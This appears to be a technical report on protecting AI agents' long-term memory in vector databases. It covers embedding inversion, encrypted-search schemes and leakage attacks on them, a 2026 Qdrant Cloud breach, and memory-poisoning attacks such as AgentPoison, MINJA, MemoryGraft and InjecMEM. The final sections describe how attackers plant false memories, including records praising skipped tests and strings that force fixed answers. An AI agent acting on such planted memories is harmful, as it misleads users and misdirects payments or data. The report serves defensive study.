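The evidence on differential privacy, which sets the amount of noise according to a formal privacy guarantee, is more disputed. Chen and colleagues count it among the defences that failed, but in their main test it cut ALGEN's ROUGE-L to between 11 and 13, about the same as the 12 they got from random vectors. At the weakest setting, classification accuracy barely changed. They didn't measure search quality. Kim and colleagues report that neither differential privacy nor ordinary noise is enough to protect against Zero2Text.

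A simpler option is to store each number in 8 bits, which many databases can already do to save space. In tests by Seputis and colleagues, this left search quality almost unchanged and cut vec2text's score for matching the original wording from 59 to 19 on one dataset, but only from 36 to 27 on another. Vec2text had again been trained on unaltered vectors, and an attacker could easily train it on vectors rounded in the same way.

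Feng and colleagues propose storing the vectors of ten generated questions about each document in place of the document's own vector. The text that vec2text recovered from these vectors shared about 27% of its words with the original on average, or 34% when the attacker knew about the defence. An agent using this defence would need an extra language-model call for every memory and would store ten times as many vectors. The questions can also reveal what a memory is about.

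Light noise or 8-bit storage is worth adding to exports and other copies that leave the main store, once the operator has checked that searches still work. Neither justifies looser permissions. A company that doesn't trust its search provider with the notes needs encryption that still lets the server compare vectors.

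## Searching encrypted vectors: distance-preserving schemes and attacks on them

AES, the cipher behind most disk and file encryption, turns a vector into bytes that look random to anyone without the key. Vectors from two notes with nearly the same meaning produce unrelated ciphertexts, so a server can't compare them without decrypting them. An ordinary vector store therefore holds readable vectors in memory while it searches.

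The customer can instead keep the key and compare the vectors on its own machine. For a million vectors of 1,000 four-byte numbers, that means downloading 4 GB. An index can narrow the download to a set of candidates, but *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the traffic still makes such systems inefficient.

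For one person's memories, though, an agent may not need the server to search. Three thousand vectors take up 12 MB, which the agent's machine can download once, decrypt and search in full. This reveals little to the server beyond when the agent adds or fetches data. Larger stores need a server that can search without the key.

### Secret scales and secret matrices

A simple scheme multiplies every vector, including the query, by the same secret number. This scales all distances by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With a secret of 5, the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3, 4).

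Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can undo this scaling by normalising the vector, which means dividing it by its length. For example, (3, 4) has length 5, so it normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Many embedding models produce vectors of length 1. For these models, normalising recovers the exact original without the secret number, and the attacker can then run vec2text on it.

Asymmetric scalar-product-preserving encryption (ASPE) uses a secret matrix M, which makes it harder to undo. It stores a record p as Mᵀp and sends a query q as M⁻¹q. When the server takes their inner product, the matrices cancel, so it gets p·q and can rank the records exactly.

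ASPE fails against an attacker who already knows some of the stored vectors, for example because the customer has stored public documents. Each known vector gives the attacker one linear equation. Later versions disguise the distances with secret formulas, but Liu and colleagues prove that the attack still works. If the disguise is linear and the vectors have 768 dimensions, an attacker can recover a query from 770 known records, and can then use 770 recovered queries to recover any other record. Squaring the distances raises the number of known records needed to about 297,000 but does not prevent the attack.

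### Scaling with random noise

Fuchsbauer, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Distance-Comparison-Preserving Symmetric Encryption*, accept some error in exchange for better security. Large vector stores already use approximate indexes, so a search can tolerate slightly wrong distances. Their distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE) scales each vector and then adds random noise of limited size:

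p′ = s·p + λ, with λ = (sβ/4) × x^(1/d) × u/‖u‖.

Here, s is the secret scale, β sets the amount of noise, and d is the number of entries in the vector. The list u contains d random numbers from a normal distribution, so u/‖u‖ is a random direction. The number x is random between 0 and 1, and taking its d-th root spreads the noise evenly through a ball of radius sβ/4.

The software encrypts queries in the same way. For any records a and b and query q, the scheme guarantees that

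if ‖a − q‖ < ‖b − q‖ − β, then ‖a′ − q′‖ < ‖b′ − q′‖.

The guarantee holds because noise on the record and the query can change the distance between them by at most sβ/4 + sβ/4 = sβ/2. In the worst case, a moves sβ/2 away from the query and b moves sβ/2 closer, which closes a gap of sβ, or β before scaling.

Scaled to length 1, the three notes in the invoice example lie at distances of 0.28, 0.89 and 1.41 from the request about the June invoice. The smaller gap between consecutive distances is 0.52, so the encrypted ranking is certain to be correct with β = 0.5. With β = 0.6, the printer-paper note and the window-seat note could change places.

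More noise gives more privacy but makes the search less accurate. In *More Than You Expect!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of accuracy in Quiver, an open-source vector database that supports DCPE, by searching for the 100 nearest records in four datasets.

| β | Share of the true nearest 100 that Quiver found |
| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 99–99.5% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 93–94% |
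| 1.6 | 69–77% |

Vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so at β = 1.6 the formal guarantee covers almost no real pair of records. The search still finds most of the right records because, in hundreds of dimensions, random noise is nearly at right angles to the difference between any two vectors, so it seldom changes their distance by close to the worst-case amount.

For vectors of length 1, the noise provides nearly all the protection, because an attacker can undo the scaling by normalising. In a vector of 768 numbers, β = 1.1 adds about as much noise as λ = 0.01 did in the vec2text tests, where 36–44% of the words still matched. At practical settings, DCPE therefore makes exact wording hard to recover but may not hide what a note is about.

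DCPE is already used in a commercial product, IronCore Labs' Cloaked AI. The company's *How It Works* acknowledges that the product trades some security for usability. The company lists clustering among the operations that customers can run on the encrypted vectors, but a server operator trying to learn about the data can run the same clustering.

### Joining encrypted vectors to an HNSW index

Liu and colleagues use DCPE to find candidates and a second kind of encryption to rank them. The customer encrypts every vector with DCPE, builds an HNSW graph on the encrypted vectors and uploads it. Searching this graph takes the same amount of computation as searching an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues set β high enough that the graph search alone finds at most about half of the true nearest neighbours. The server therefore fetches more candidates than the agent needs, then uses the second encryption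 to compare them exactly and pick the best.

For these comparisons, the server also stores a larger ciphertext of each vector. From the ciphertexts of records a and b and query q, it can compute

Z = 2rₐr_b r_q(‖a − q‖² − ‖b − q‖²),

where the three r's are secret positive random numbers. If Z is negative, a is nearer. The random numbers are meant to hide how much nearer.

For 768-number vectors, each comparison takes about 3,100 multiplications, compared with 38 million for an earlier method of exact encrypted comparison. The two ciphertexts together are about nine times the size of the original vector. An encrypted query is about 28 KB.

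On datasets of about a million vectors, the scheme was up to 1,000 times as fast as earlier systems at similar accuracy. Part of that speed advantage comes from weaker privacy, because some of the earlier systems also hide which records a search touches and this one doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that the server can see the links in the graph, which show roughly which records are neighbours.

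The exact comparisons also reveal more than the security proof suggests. The proof treats each value of Z as if it were a random number, but a server can compute Z for every pair of records. For any four records, the results satisfy

Z₁₂Z₃₄ − Z₁₃Z₂₄ + Z₁₄Z₂₃ = 0,

because every term contains the same random factors. Unrelated random numbers would not satisfy this equation. The server therefore learns more than which record is nearer, and the method needs further analysis before an operator relies on it.

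The scheme suits a store that keeps changing, because the customer can encrypt each new memory and send it to the server to add to the graph, and the server can delete records without the customer's help. But any program that searches needs the secret key. If employees share an agent, the encryption does not separate their memories from one another, and an attacker who takes over the agent also gets the key.

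### CAPRISE and the distances among records

A server needs the distance from a query to each record, but not the distances between records. DCPE preserves both. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant, CAPRISE, that moves some of the noise from the queries to the records.

| Scheme | Maximum noise on a query | Maximum noise on a record | Gap that keeps its order, query to records | Gap that keeps its order, among records |
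| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCPE | sβ/4 | sβ/4 | β | β |
| CAPRISE | sβ/8 | 3sβ/8 | β | 1.5β |

The noise on a query and a record still adds up to sβ/2, so searches keep the same guarantee. Ye and colleagues' own limits show that CAPRISE preserves the order of distances among records less reliably than DCPE, but that any gap larger than 1.5β survives. Their conclusion that CAPRISE does not preserve this order is therefore too strong. In their tests, a server that ranked records by distance from another record got closer to the true ranking with DCPE than with CAPRISE at every vector size. At their recommended setting of β = 0.2, however, the noise changes the squared distance between two records by only about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 4, so distinct groups of notes would remain easy to see.

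CAPRISE encrypted 2,339 vectors per second, compared with a reported 250–300 for RemoteRAG, an earlier system based on partially homomorphic encryption. For a batch of 128 texts, encryption added 15 milliseconds to the 80 milliseconds the embedding model took.

The researchers also ran vec2text on the encrypted vectors. BLEU, a score out of 100 for matching sequences of words, fell from 83.0 to 12.4. A score for matching individual words, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell less sharply, from 0.95 to 0.49.

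Even this result may overstate the protection. The test used a scale of s = 3, and the paper does not report whether the attacker normalised the vectors first. Once normalised, an encrypted vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.997 with the original, whereas the noise that nearly stopped vec2text from recovering exact wording in 2023 lowered the similarity to 0.96. Much of the fall in BLEU could therefore come from the scaling, which an attacker can undo with one division.

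CAPRISE also blurs the query before encrypting it, so the server can't easily recognise a repeated question. The agent therefore has to fetch extra records to be sure of getting the right ones. With 100,000 stored vectors of 768 numbers, it needs 108 records to find the true top ten at the weaker of two privacy settings, and 571 at the stronger. The agent decrypts them all on its own machine and ranks them again.

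### Learning topics from repeated results

All these schemes let the server see which records it returns. In a November 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues show that this alone can reveal what the records are about. Their attack, SAGE, doesn't use the encrypted vectors and works against any system in which the server can recognise the same record in the results of different searches. They include Liu and colleagues' HNSW scheme and older ASPE-type designs in this group, but Quiver is the only encrypted system they attacked. CAPRISE is probably vulnerable too, because it also returns recognisable records.

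The attacker in their tests is the server's operator, or an intruder who can watch the server for a long time. This attacker has no key, sends no queries and changes nothing. For each search, the attacker records the set of identifiers returned, without their order or similarity scores. Records about the same subject tend to appear together, so the attacker measures the link between records j and l as

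W = (searches that returned both) / (searches that returned either).

In the paper's example, five searches over seven medical records return {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6}. The link between two records is the number of searches that return both, divided by the number that return at least one of them. It is 1 for records 5 and 6, 2/3 for records 1 and 2, and 1/4 for records 4 and 5. A clustering program can then separate records 1 to 4 from records 5 to 7. One group might be about the heart and the other about the skin, but the identifiers don't show which is which.

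The attacker needs outside knowledge to name the groups. Both versions of SAGE assume the attacker knows the list of possible categories. SAGE-Dist also uses an estimate of how common each category is, and matches the largest group to the most common category. For a hospital, this estimate might come from published statistics. SAGE-Known uses the true categories of a few records, here a random 1%, and spreads these labels along the strongest links. Both versions then assign each search the most common category among its results.

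The researchers tested the attack on news articles, questions from Yahoo Answers, medical exam questions and images. The attacker watched 2,000 searches that each returned 100 records. The table shows the share of records the attacker labelled correctly.

| Data | Categories | Always guessing the most common category | SAGE-Dist | SAGE-Known | SAGE-Known on Quiver, β = 1.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
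| News | 4 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8% | 36.1% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| Medical questions | 21 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Images | 100 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% | 27.1% |

SAGE-Known also identified the subject of 87.4% of the searches on the news data and 52.5% on the medical data. If the searches came from an agent, this would show the server what the agent's users are asking about.

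SAGE-Dist is much less dependable. It did worse than simple guessing on two of the datasets, and its accuracy on the news articles varied widely from run to run. It often formed reasonable groups but gave them the wrong names, especially when several categories were about equally common.

An attacker can do real damage with only a few known records. With labels for 0.1% of the news articles, about 52 out of 52,010, SAGE-Known still reached 81.6%. With 1% of labels known, it reached 80.0% from only 100 observed searches. A much simpler method, which copies the label of the known record with the strongest link, got 79.8% in the main test, so the leak is easy to exploit without SAGE's more elaborate steps.

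These figures probably overstate the danger to a typical agent. Each record in the tests belonged to exactly one category from a known list, whereas a note such as "Dana Osei is on sick leave, so hold the June invoices" belongs to at least two. Agents also usually fetch five or ten memories at a time, which reveals less, because SAGE-Known's accuracy at first rose with the number of results per search. An agent using CAPRISE would lose that advantage because it fetches a hundred or more records to hide its query.

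SAGE recovers categories and no text. That can still be serious if the category is a diagnosis, a lawsuit or a planned dismissal.

### Noise and changing identifiers as defences

Increasing Quiver's noise by raising β from 0.02 to 1.6 reduced the share of correct search results from about 99% to 69–77%, but changed the accuracy of the SAGE-Known attack by less than one percentage point on every dataset. This is probably because noise mostly replaces one nearby record with another on the same subject, which leaves the groups intact.

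Replacing each identifier with a fixed code name doesn't help either, because the attacker only needs to recognise the same record again. Zhang and colleagues prove that this replacement leaves the links unchanged.

They also simulated code names that change after every 50 searches.

| Data | No change of code names | Changing, attacker recognises the known records in every period | Changing, attacker recognises them only in the first period |
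| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 84.3% | 76% | 29% |
| Yahoo Answers | 64.9% | 45% | 19% |

This helps a great deal if the attacker loses track of the known records, but the simulation assumes that nothing else connects a record's old and new names. In a real system, the encrypted vector would link the two names unless the customer re-encrypted it each time the record was renamed. The researchers present the test as a measure of how much the attack depends on recognisable records, not as a finished defence.

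### Homomorphic encryption and private retrieval

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. Partially homomorphic schemes allow only some operations, such as adding two ciphertexts or multiplying one by a plaintext number. These two operations are enough to compute inner products between an encrypted query and records that the server holds in plain text. RemoteRAG works this way, and Ye and colleagues note that its documents stay readable on the server. RemoteRAG can therefore hide an agent's question from the owner of a document collection, but not the agent's memories from a storage provider.

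Hiding the records as well requires fully homomorphic encryption, or a protocol in which several servers each hold a meaningless share of the data. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of trusted hardware for agents, puts the overhead of both at two to four orders of magnitude for work with large language models, which is only a rough guide to vector search. At that rate, a 10-millisecond search would take between 1 and 100 seconds. The agent must also fetch the best-matching notes after it decrypts the scores, and an ordinary request for them would show the server which ones it chose.

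Private information retrieval lets an agent fetch a record without revealing to the server which one it chose. In a basic version, the agent sends an encrypted 1 for the record it wants and an encrypted 0 for every other record. The server multiplies each record by its encrypted number and adds the results, which gives an encryption of the chosen record. The server has to process every record, since skipping one would show that the agent didn't want it.

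Servan-Schreiber, Langowski and Devadas (2021), in *Lightweight Private Similarity Search*, reported that earlier protocols for private vector search either performed poorly or put a heavy load on the client. Newer systems reduce the work. In Pacmann, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the client searches a neighbour graph itself, privately fetching the links and vectors it needs over several rounds. Zhang and colleagues count Pacmann and Panther, a single-server system from 2025, among the designs that hide which records a search touches. SAGE does not work against these designs, but they demand more computation, communication or deployment effort.

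Private retrieval also conflicts with two ordinary database controls. Because the server can't identify which record it returned, it can't use a simple row-level rule to check whether the caller may read that record, and its audit log can't show what the caller read. The agent's software would have to check permissions and log reads instead, and an intruder who controlled the agent could switch off both.

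Feng and colleagues replace the stored vectors with "shadow queries", ten vectors for each document, but leave the user's query unprotected. The server receives the query's vector and can run vec2text on it. The software shuffles the stored vectors so that an attacker can't easily group them by document. However, vectors from the same document should often appear in the same search results, so an attacker who counted how often vectors appear together, as SAGE does, might be able to regroup them. Search quality held up well in most tests, with changes of between −0.07 and +0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

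### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that other software on the machine, including the cloud provider's, can't read. Before sending the decryption key, the customer asks the hardware for a signed statement of which code is running there, which is called remote attestation. The vector store can then decrypt the vectors inside the protected area and search them normally, with no loss of accuracy.

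The area can be a small part of one program or a whole virtual machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP support whole virtual machines, which Forough and colleagues consider more practical for complete agent services. However, the customer then has to trust everything running in the machine. On NVIDIA's H100 graphics processors, the protection reduces throughput by only 4–8% when running language models. The survey gives no figure for vector search.

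The cloud provider may still learn something from timing or memory access patterns. With an HNSW index, these patterns could in principle reveal which part of the graph a search visited. The provider can also restart the machine from an old copy of its data. An agent restored to month-old memory might send the invoices to the accountant whom Dana Osei replaced, even though the machine would be running the right code and would pass attestation. Preventing this requires a separate check that the data is current.

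| Method | What the server can learn | Speed | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES, with the search on the agent's machine | When the agent adds or fetches data, and how much | Fast for a few thousand vectors | Standard tools |
| DCPE | Approximate distances and which records it returns | Close to an ordinary search | Commercial and open-source products |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | No vectors or scores, but possibly which notes the agent fetches afterwards | Roughly 100 to 10,000 times slower | Impractical for interactive use |
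| Private retrieval | That a search took place, but not which records it returned | Slower, sometimes with several rounds of messages | Research systems |
| Shadow queries | The user's query, the results and the general content of each document | Ordinary search over ten times as many vectors | Research system |
| Trusted hardware | Timing and memory-access patterns | Small slowdown when running language models | Available from major chip makers, but little tested for agent memory |

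For a large store on a cloud server that the company doesn't trust, trusted hardware currently offers the best balance. DCPE is easier to add to an existing database and better than leaving vectors readable, if the company can accept that anyone with access to the server can infer roughly what its notes and searches are about.

### Agent memory lags behind model inference

Most work on trusted hardware for AI protects a language model while it answers a single request. Forough and colleagues reported in May 2026 that protection for persistent agent memory is "much less mature" and that no deployed trusted-hardware framework protects long-term vector stores. Of the seven systems they compare most closely, only CAEC directly protects the confidentiality of memory. It lets agents on Arm processors share a protected region of memory, but it does not include a vector store.

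A company can already run an ordinary vector database in a protected virtual machine, but it would have to build the other parts itself. The survey lists these as a check of the hardware before each retrieval, permissions for several users within one protected store, evidence that results are current and come from a known source, and integration with existing software such as pgvector. Protecting an agent's memory is harder than protecting a model for one request because the memory has to survive restarts, updates and moves between machines, while the data for a single request can disappear when the answer is finished.

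### After the results reach the prompt

Encrypted search protects a note only until the agent uses it. In Ye and colleagues' design, the agent's machine decrypts the retrieved files and adds their text to the user's question. If an outside company runs the language model, it can then read the note about Dana Osei.

CAPRISE runs the embedding model on the user's machine, which keeps the text away from outside embedding services. If an agent encrypts its vectors but sends every note to an online embedding service, the encryption protects the notes from the database provider but not from the embedding service.

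Running the language model on trusted hardware can keep the prompt from the cloud provider. But the model still has to read the text, and it can repeat a confidential note in an answer or pass it to a tool. Forough and colleagues stress that hardware protection doesn't stop an agent from leaking data in this way after reading malicious instructions.

Encryption also prevents the server from scanning memories for such instructions. The agent's software has to check each note before encrypting it or after decrypting it, because a planted note about the invoices will decrypt as correctly as the real one.

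## The Qdrant Cloud breach of late 2026

A company that stores readable vectors with a cloud provider depends on that provider to keep intruders out. In late November 2026, intruders gained administrative access to part of Qdrant Cloud, the managed service built on Qdrant's open-source vector store. Qdrant sent its customers a notice under its data processing agreement, and Antipov (2026) reported the notice's contents in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*.

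The intruders got in with stolen credentials that Qdrant had created to automate internal operations. These gave them administrator access to part of the service's management systems. From there they obtained more credentials for the systems that run customers' clusters (the one or more servers that hold each customer's database). Qdrant has not explained how the first credentials were stolen.

### From late November to December 6

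| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late November | Intruders enter the cloud infrastructure |
| December 3 | Qdrant's security team notices suspicious activity |
| December 3, 15:10–15:55 | The web console, the cloud API and downloads of software images for Hybrid Cloud customers stop working properly |
| December 3, 19:54 | Qdrant announces maintenance in six Azure regions |
| December 6, 14:23 | Qdrant posts the first of six notices of urgent security maintenance, for the same six regions |
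| December 6, 15:00–22:45 | Planned windows for replacing the machines under customers' clusters |

Antipov attributes the December 3 disruption to a change in database credentials and describes it as further interference by the intruders after Qdrant had detected them. Service returned once Qdrant reset the compromised credentials.

Customers who followed only the status page would have had little reason to suspect a breach that day. *Qdrant Cloud* (2026) on outages.live, which copies notices from the status page, lists no incident for the 45-minute disruption. That evening's notice warned that some machines might restart and did not mention security.

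The notices of December 6 were more urgent. In *Security maintenance* (2026), Qdrant told customers in Azure's West US 2 region that every cluster would be down for about 30 minutes while the company replaced the underlying machines. It gave the same estimate for Southeast Asia and, according to outages.live's *Qdrant Cloud outage, Dec 6 2026 (ongoing)* (2026), for Japan East and UK South. The estimate for Germany West Central and East US was up to 60 minutes.

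Even clusters spread over several machines had to go offline, though an operator can usually replace the machines one at a time and keep the database running. Qdrant therefore seems to have put speed or thoroughness ahead of availability. The notices don't mention the breach, but the timing makes a connection very likely.

### What Qdrant has confirmed

Qdrant has confirmed that intruders gained administrative access and stole credentials for systems that run customers' clusters. It has not established whether they copied data from any cluster, and it can't rule out that they copied customers' names and email addresses. As of December 6, the number of affected customers and the intruders' identity were unknown.

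Qdrant also had not said how far the breach reached into each version of its service. The maintenance notices state that Hybrid Cloud and clusters in other regions "are not affected", but this refers to the downtime. Qdrant Cloud also runs on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the notices don't establish that customers there were unaffected by the breach.

Without a technical account of the intrusion, any judgement about which controls would have helped is analysis, based on how those controls normally work.

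### Roles and API keys

Qdrant's *Security & Access Control* describes API keys that customers can restrict to read-only access or to particular collections. These limits apply to anyone who uses the key, including someone who has stolen it.

The rules attached to access keys don't restrict someone who administers the platform. Customers' programs can already manage clusters and authentication through a Qdrant interface, according to DBTA's *Updates to Qdrant Cloud Boost Automation, Security, and Observability*. An intruder with similar powers over other people's clusters could issue a new key or change the rules for existing ones. Someone who controls the machine itself could copy the database's files without a key. The platform also enforces the network rules that separate customers, so its administrators can change those too.

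Qdrant says it never stores API keys in plain text, so the intruders probably couldn't read them from storage. But an agent sends its key with each request, and an intruder who controlled the receiving server could capture it. Customers therefore have good reason to replace their keys even if nobody stole a stored copy.

### Disk encryption on a running server

Qdrant encrypts every storage volume in its managed cloud, as ScyllaDB does in its own. ScyllaDB says this encryption is meant to prevent breaches through physical access to disks, which the intruders at Qdrant did not need.

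When a cluster starts, the platform obtains the key and unlocks the volume. The operating system then decrypts data whenever a permitted program reads it, so the database and any other program an administrator runs on the machine receive ordinary text and vectors. If a cluster stored the note about Dana Osei, an intruder with administrator access could read it in plain text.

Encryption would still protect a copied volume if the thief had no permission to use its key. But a platform administrator often has that permission, because the platform has to restart customers' clusters automatically.

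TLS doesn't help here either, because its protection ends at the server.

### Keys held by the customer

Some providers let customers control the encryption key. Qdrant offers this only in its Premium tier, through the key-management services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Usually, a data key encrypts the disk, and the customer's master key encrypts the data key. To unlock the disk, the platform has to send the key service a request to decrypt the data key. The customer can log and refuse these requests.

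This would not have kept an intruder out of a running cluster, because its disk was already unlocked. It might have exposed an intruder who copied a disk and attached the copy to another machine, since that requires a new request to the key service, but the customer would have had to notice that request among those from ordinary restarts.

The main advantage comes after a breach is discovered, when a customer could have withdrawn the key without waiting for Qdrant to secure its systems. Confluent, which hosts data streams, also cites the ability to disable its access as a reason for customers to use their own keys. A running server may keep the data key in memory after the customer withdraws the master key, so the customer should also shut down the cluster. The agent then has no memory until the customer restores access. Withdrawing the key does not protect anything the intruder has already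 copied in readable form.

Vendors sometimes promise more than this. Chroma's *Customer-Managed Encryption Keys* (2025) claims that data stays "opaque to everyone—including Chroma administrators" unless the customer authorises a specific operation. This claim is more convincing for a store that is not in use, because an agent that searches its memory all day needs that authorisation all day, and an intruder who controls the search service may be able to use it too.

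The term "customer-managed" also covers different arrangements. Customers of Zilliz, another vector-database company, manage their keys in Amazon's key service. ServiceNow's *Cloud Encryption with Key Management* explains that customer-managed keys stay on ServiceNow's own infrastructure, although the customer can replace or withdraw them. A buyer should ask where the key is stored and which of the provider's accounts can use it. The customer would need encryption in use to hide the vectors from a platform administrator while the server searches them.

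### Running the database elsewhere

Qdrant also sells two versions that run on the customer's machines. In one, Hybrid Cloud, the database runs on the customer's infrastructure and is managed through Qdrant's cloud console. Qdrant says it has no access to the stored data, API keys, backups or database logs. If that separation held, the intruders could not have used Qdrant's own access to read a Hybrid Cloud customer's memories.

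The customer still depends on Qdrant's management systems, as the failed image downloads on December 3 showed. An intruder who controlled the source of those images could try to send customers altered software. Qdrant signs its images, and the signature identifies its GitHub repository. Administrative access to the cloud alone would not be enough to forge the signature, but the signature protects customers only if they check it before running the software. There is no evidence that the intruders altered any images.

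Private Cloud has no connection to Qdrant's console, so it would have avoided this route into the database. But operators of self-hosted open-source servers have to set up API keys, TLS and audit logging themselves, whereas Qdrant Cloud turns them on by default. UpGuard and Orca found many vector stores whose operators had not set up API keys.

Operators who host their own servers also have to install fixes. According to Positive Technologies' entry for CVE-2026-25628, the flaw that let read-only callers write to files on Qdrant servers did not affect Qdrant Cloud, but self-hosting operators had to upgrade. A company with a capable security team may be safer running the database itself, but a small firm that does so could easily trade the risk of a rare breach at its provider for the more common risk of a badly configured server.

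### Credentials that expire

Qdrant hasn't said how long the stolen automation credentials were valid. If they had expired after an hour, a thief who copied one set would have had far less time to use it than the days between late November and December 3.

Expiry would have helped less if the intruders had controlled the machine that requests new credentials, because it could have kept supplying them. An hour is also long enough to copy a small database or create a second way in. The intruders used their first credentials to get others, so those would have needed short lifetimes too.

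Tighter permissions might have made more difference. A program that only needs to restart clusters shouldn't have credentials that let it collect other credentials or read customer data. Credentials are a common target at companies like Qdrant. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that hackers also took credentials from Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, in October 2026.

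### Reads that left no record

The intruders had credentials that let them read the directory of Qdrant Cloud users. Qdrant did not log reads of this directory, so its investigators cannot tell from logs whether anyone copied the names and email addresses in it.

A read log could have shown which entries the intruders read, or given good evidence that they read none. Qdrant could then have told each customer whether the intruders had read their entries. An alert on the log might have revealed the intrusion before December 3, because a program that suddenly reads the whole directory is unusual. Qdrant has since expanded its logging, replaced credentials and restricted network access to the affected systems.

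Operators often log changes but not reads, because reads are far more numerous. For agent memory, logging reads can take little storage. If 40 employees each make 50 requests a day and each request retrieves five memories, the log would contain 10,000 record identifiers a day, or about 360 KB at 36 bytes each.

Qdrant's customers have an audit log for their clusters. It records operations made through the Qdrant API, according to Plushcap's *Now available on Qdrant Cloud*, a summary of a company announcement. An intruder who copied files directly from the server would not have used that API, so a clean audit log doesn't rule out data theft.

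Qdrant's *Secure Every Deployment* says clusters send their telemetry and logs to the company's management systems in the United States. Qdrant hasn't said whether the intruders could reach the part of those systems that stores this data. A customer can reduce this risk by having the agent's software keep its own record of every search and write, in an account that the database provider can't change.

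### What customers should check

Qdrant advises customers to replace the API keys for their clusters, search the available logs for unauthorised connections, and look for unexpected changes in their databases. It also warns of phishing messages that use the breach as a pretext. Its staff won't ask for passwords, keys or payments in connection with the incident.

A company whose agents keep memory in Qdrant Cloud should do more than issue new API keys. It should also search the memories for pasted passwords and access keys, and replace every one it finds. It should treat a note as exposed even if the cluster held only the note's vector. If the notes contain personal data about customers or patients, the company may also have a legal duty to report the breach.

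Unexpected writes deserve the most attention, because an agent may act on them long after Qdrant has removed the intruders. Replacing the machines doesn't solve this problem, because the replacement has to preserve customers' data, which would include any planted memory.

The company should ideally compare the store with a backup made before late November and kept outside Qdrant. Suppose a backup from November 15 holds 8,000 memories, and the agent's own log shows 412 additions and 12 deletions since then. The store should now hold 8,400. The company needs to explain any discrepancy, but even if the total matches, someone may have edited a memory, so it also has to compare the texts, vectors and permission metadata. Changed metadata could open a private note to other users. Sorting by date isn't enough, because an intruder who can write a record can give it any date.

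Without a suitable backup, the company can check each memory against the agent's write log, or against the original conversation if it still has a copy. Signatures made when the agent first saved its memories would make this check more reliable. A company with none of these records should first review the memories that could do the most harm, such as payment details, email addresses and standing instructions. In the invoice example, an employee would confirm Dana Osei's address with her directly. Until the review is finished, the agent should ask for approval before sending money or confidential files.

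If the company finds a planted memory, it also has to check what the agent wrote after reading it, because the agent may have copied the false address into a summary or a new note.

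## False memories planted through ordinary use: InjecMEM and related experiments

The intruders at Qdrant needed stolen credentials to reach customers' databases. An attacker who only wants to plant a false memory may not need credentials, because the agent already has permission to write to the database and can save the memory for them.

Suppose a stranger emails the owner of the small firm to say that Dana Osei has a new address for invoices. When the agent summarises the morning's email, it saves a note about the new address. The database accepts the write because it recognises the agent's login, and encryption protects the note in transit and on disk. The audit log records an entry such as "Agent service added one memory", which looks the same as the entry for the owner's instruction. Next month's invoices go to the stranger even though access control, encryption and logging all worked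 as designed.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four situations in which agents write to long-term memory. An agent may save something because it follows an instruction in a piece of text, because it has standing instructions to keep useful facts, because it is summarizing a long conversation, or because it has finished a task and records the steps for next time. Outside text can influence the agent in all four situations, and agents typically save the result without any check on its content.

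### From database access to ordinary requests

Early attacks wrote to the database directly instead of going through the agent. *AgentPoison* (2024) added poisoned records to an agent's memory or document collection. The search returns these records when a request contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. With fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average and barely affected normal performance. Ordinary access control is a good defence against this attack, because the attacker needs write access to the database.

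In MINJA, the attack described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory holds everyone's past requests. The attacker sends requests containing a plausible false premise, for example that one patient's records have moved to another patient's number. The agent reasons from the premise and saves that reasoning to memory. The attacker then repeats the request with less and less explanation, until the saved record resembles normal use. When a clinician later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve that record and look up the wrong person. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, puts MINJA's injection success rate at about 98%.

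*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that earlier attacks assumed direct access to the store or to the agent, which an attacker would need a user's credentials to get. The objection is fair for a personal assistant but weaker for an agent shared by a whole company, because every employee already has a login.

An attacker can also reach a personal agent through the documents it reads. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) hid their attack in project documentation such as a README file. Their test agent, MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, runs code it finds in documents. The code in the attacker's file built a memory store containing both records of normal work and records that presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping tests, as past successes. The agent tends to imitate methods that seem to have worked before. An operator can block this route by not letting the agent run code from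 documents.

### InjecMEM's single message

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to one message. The attacker can't read or edit the memory store and doesn't know which embedding model it uses. Most of the message is made up of words people often use when asking about a chosen subject, such as health, so the memory system files it under that subject and tends to retrieve it when someone asks a related question.

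The rest is a short string that pushes the language model towards a fixed answer. The researchers found the string by running an automated search on their own copy of the model. The attacker can't predict which other memories will surround the string in a later prompt, so the search tried it at many positions in sample prompts of different lengths.

Tian and colleagues tested the attack mainly on MemoryOS, a memory system that groups conversations by topic, and also on MemGPT, which saves past interactions and finds them by similarity. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model.

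| Result for later questions on the chosen subject | MemoryOS | MemGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The search returned the planted record | 46.5% | 37.2% |
| The agent gave the fixed answer, if the search had returned the record | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Both happened | 35.6% | 18.1% |

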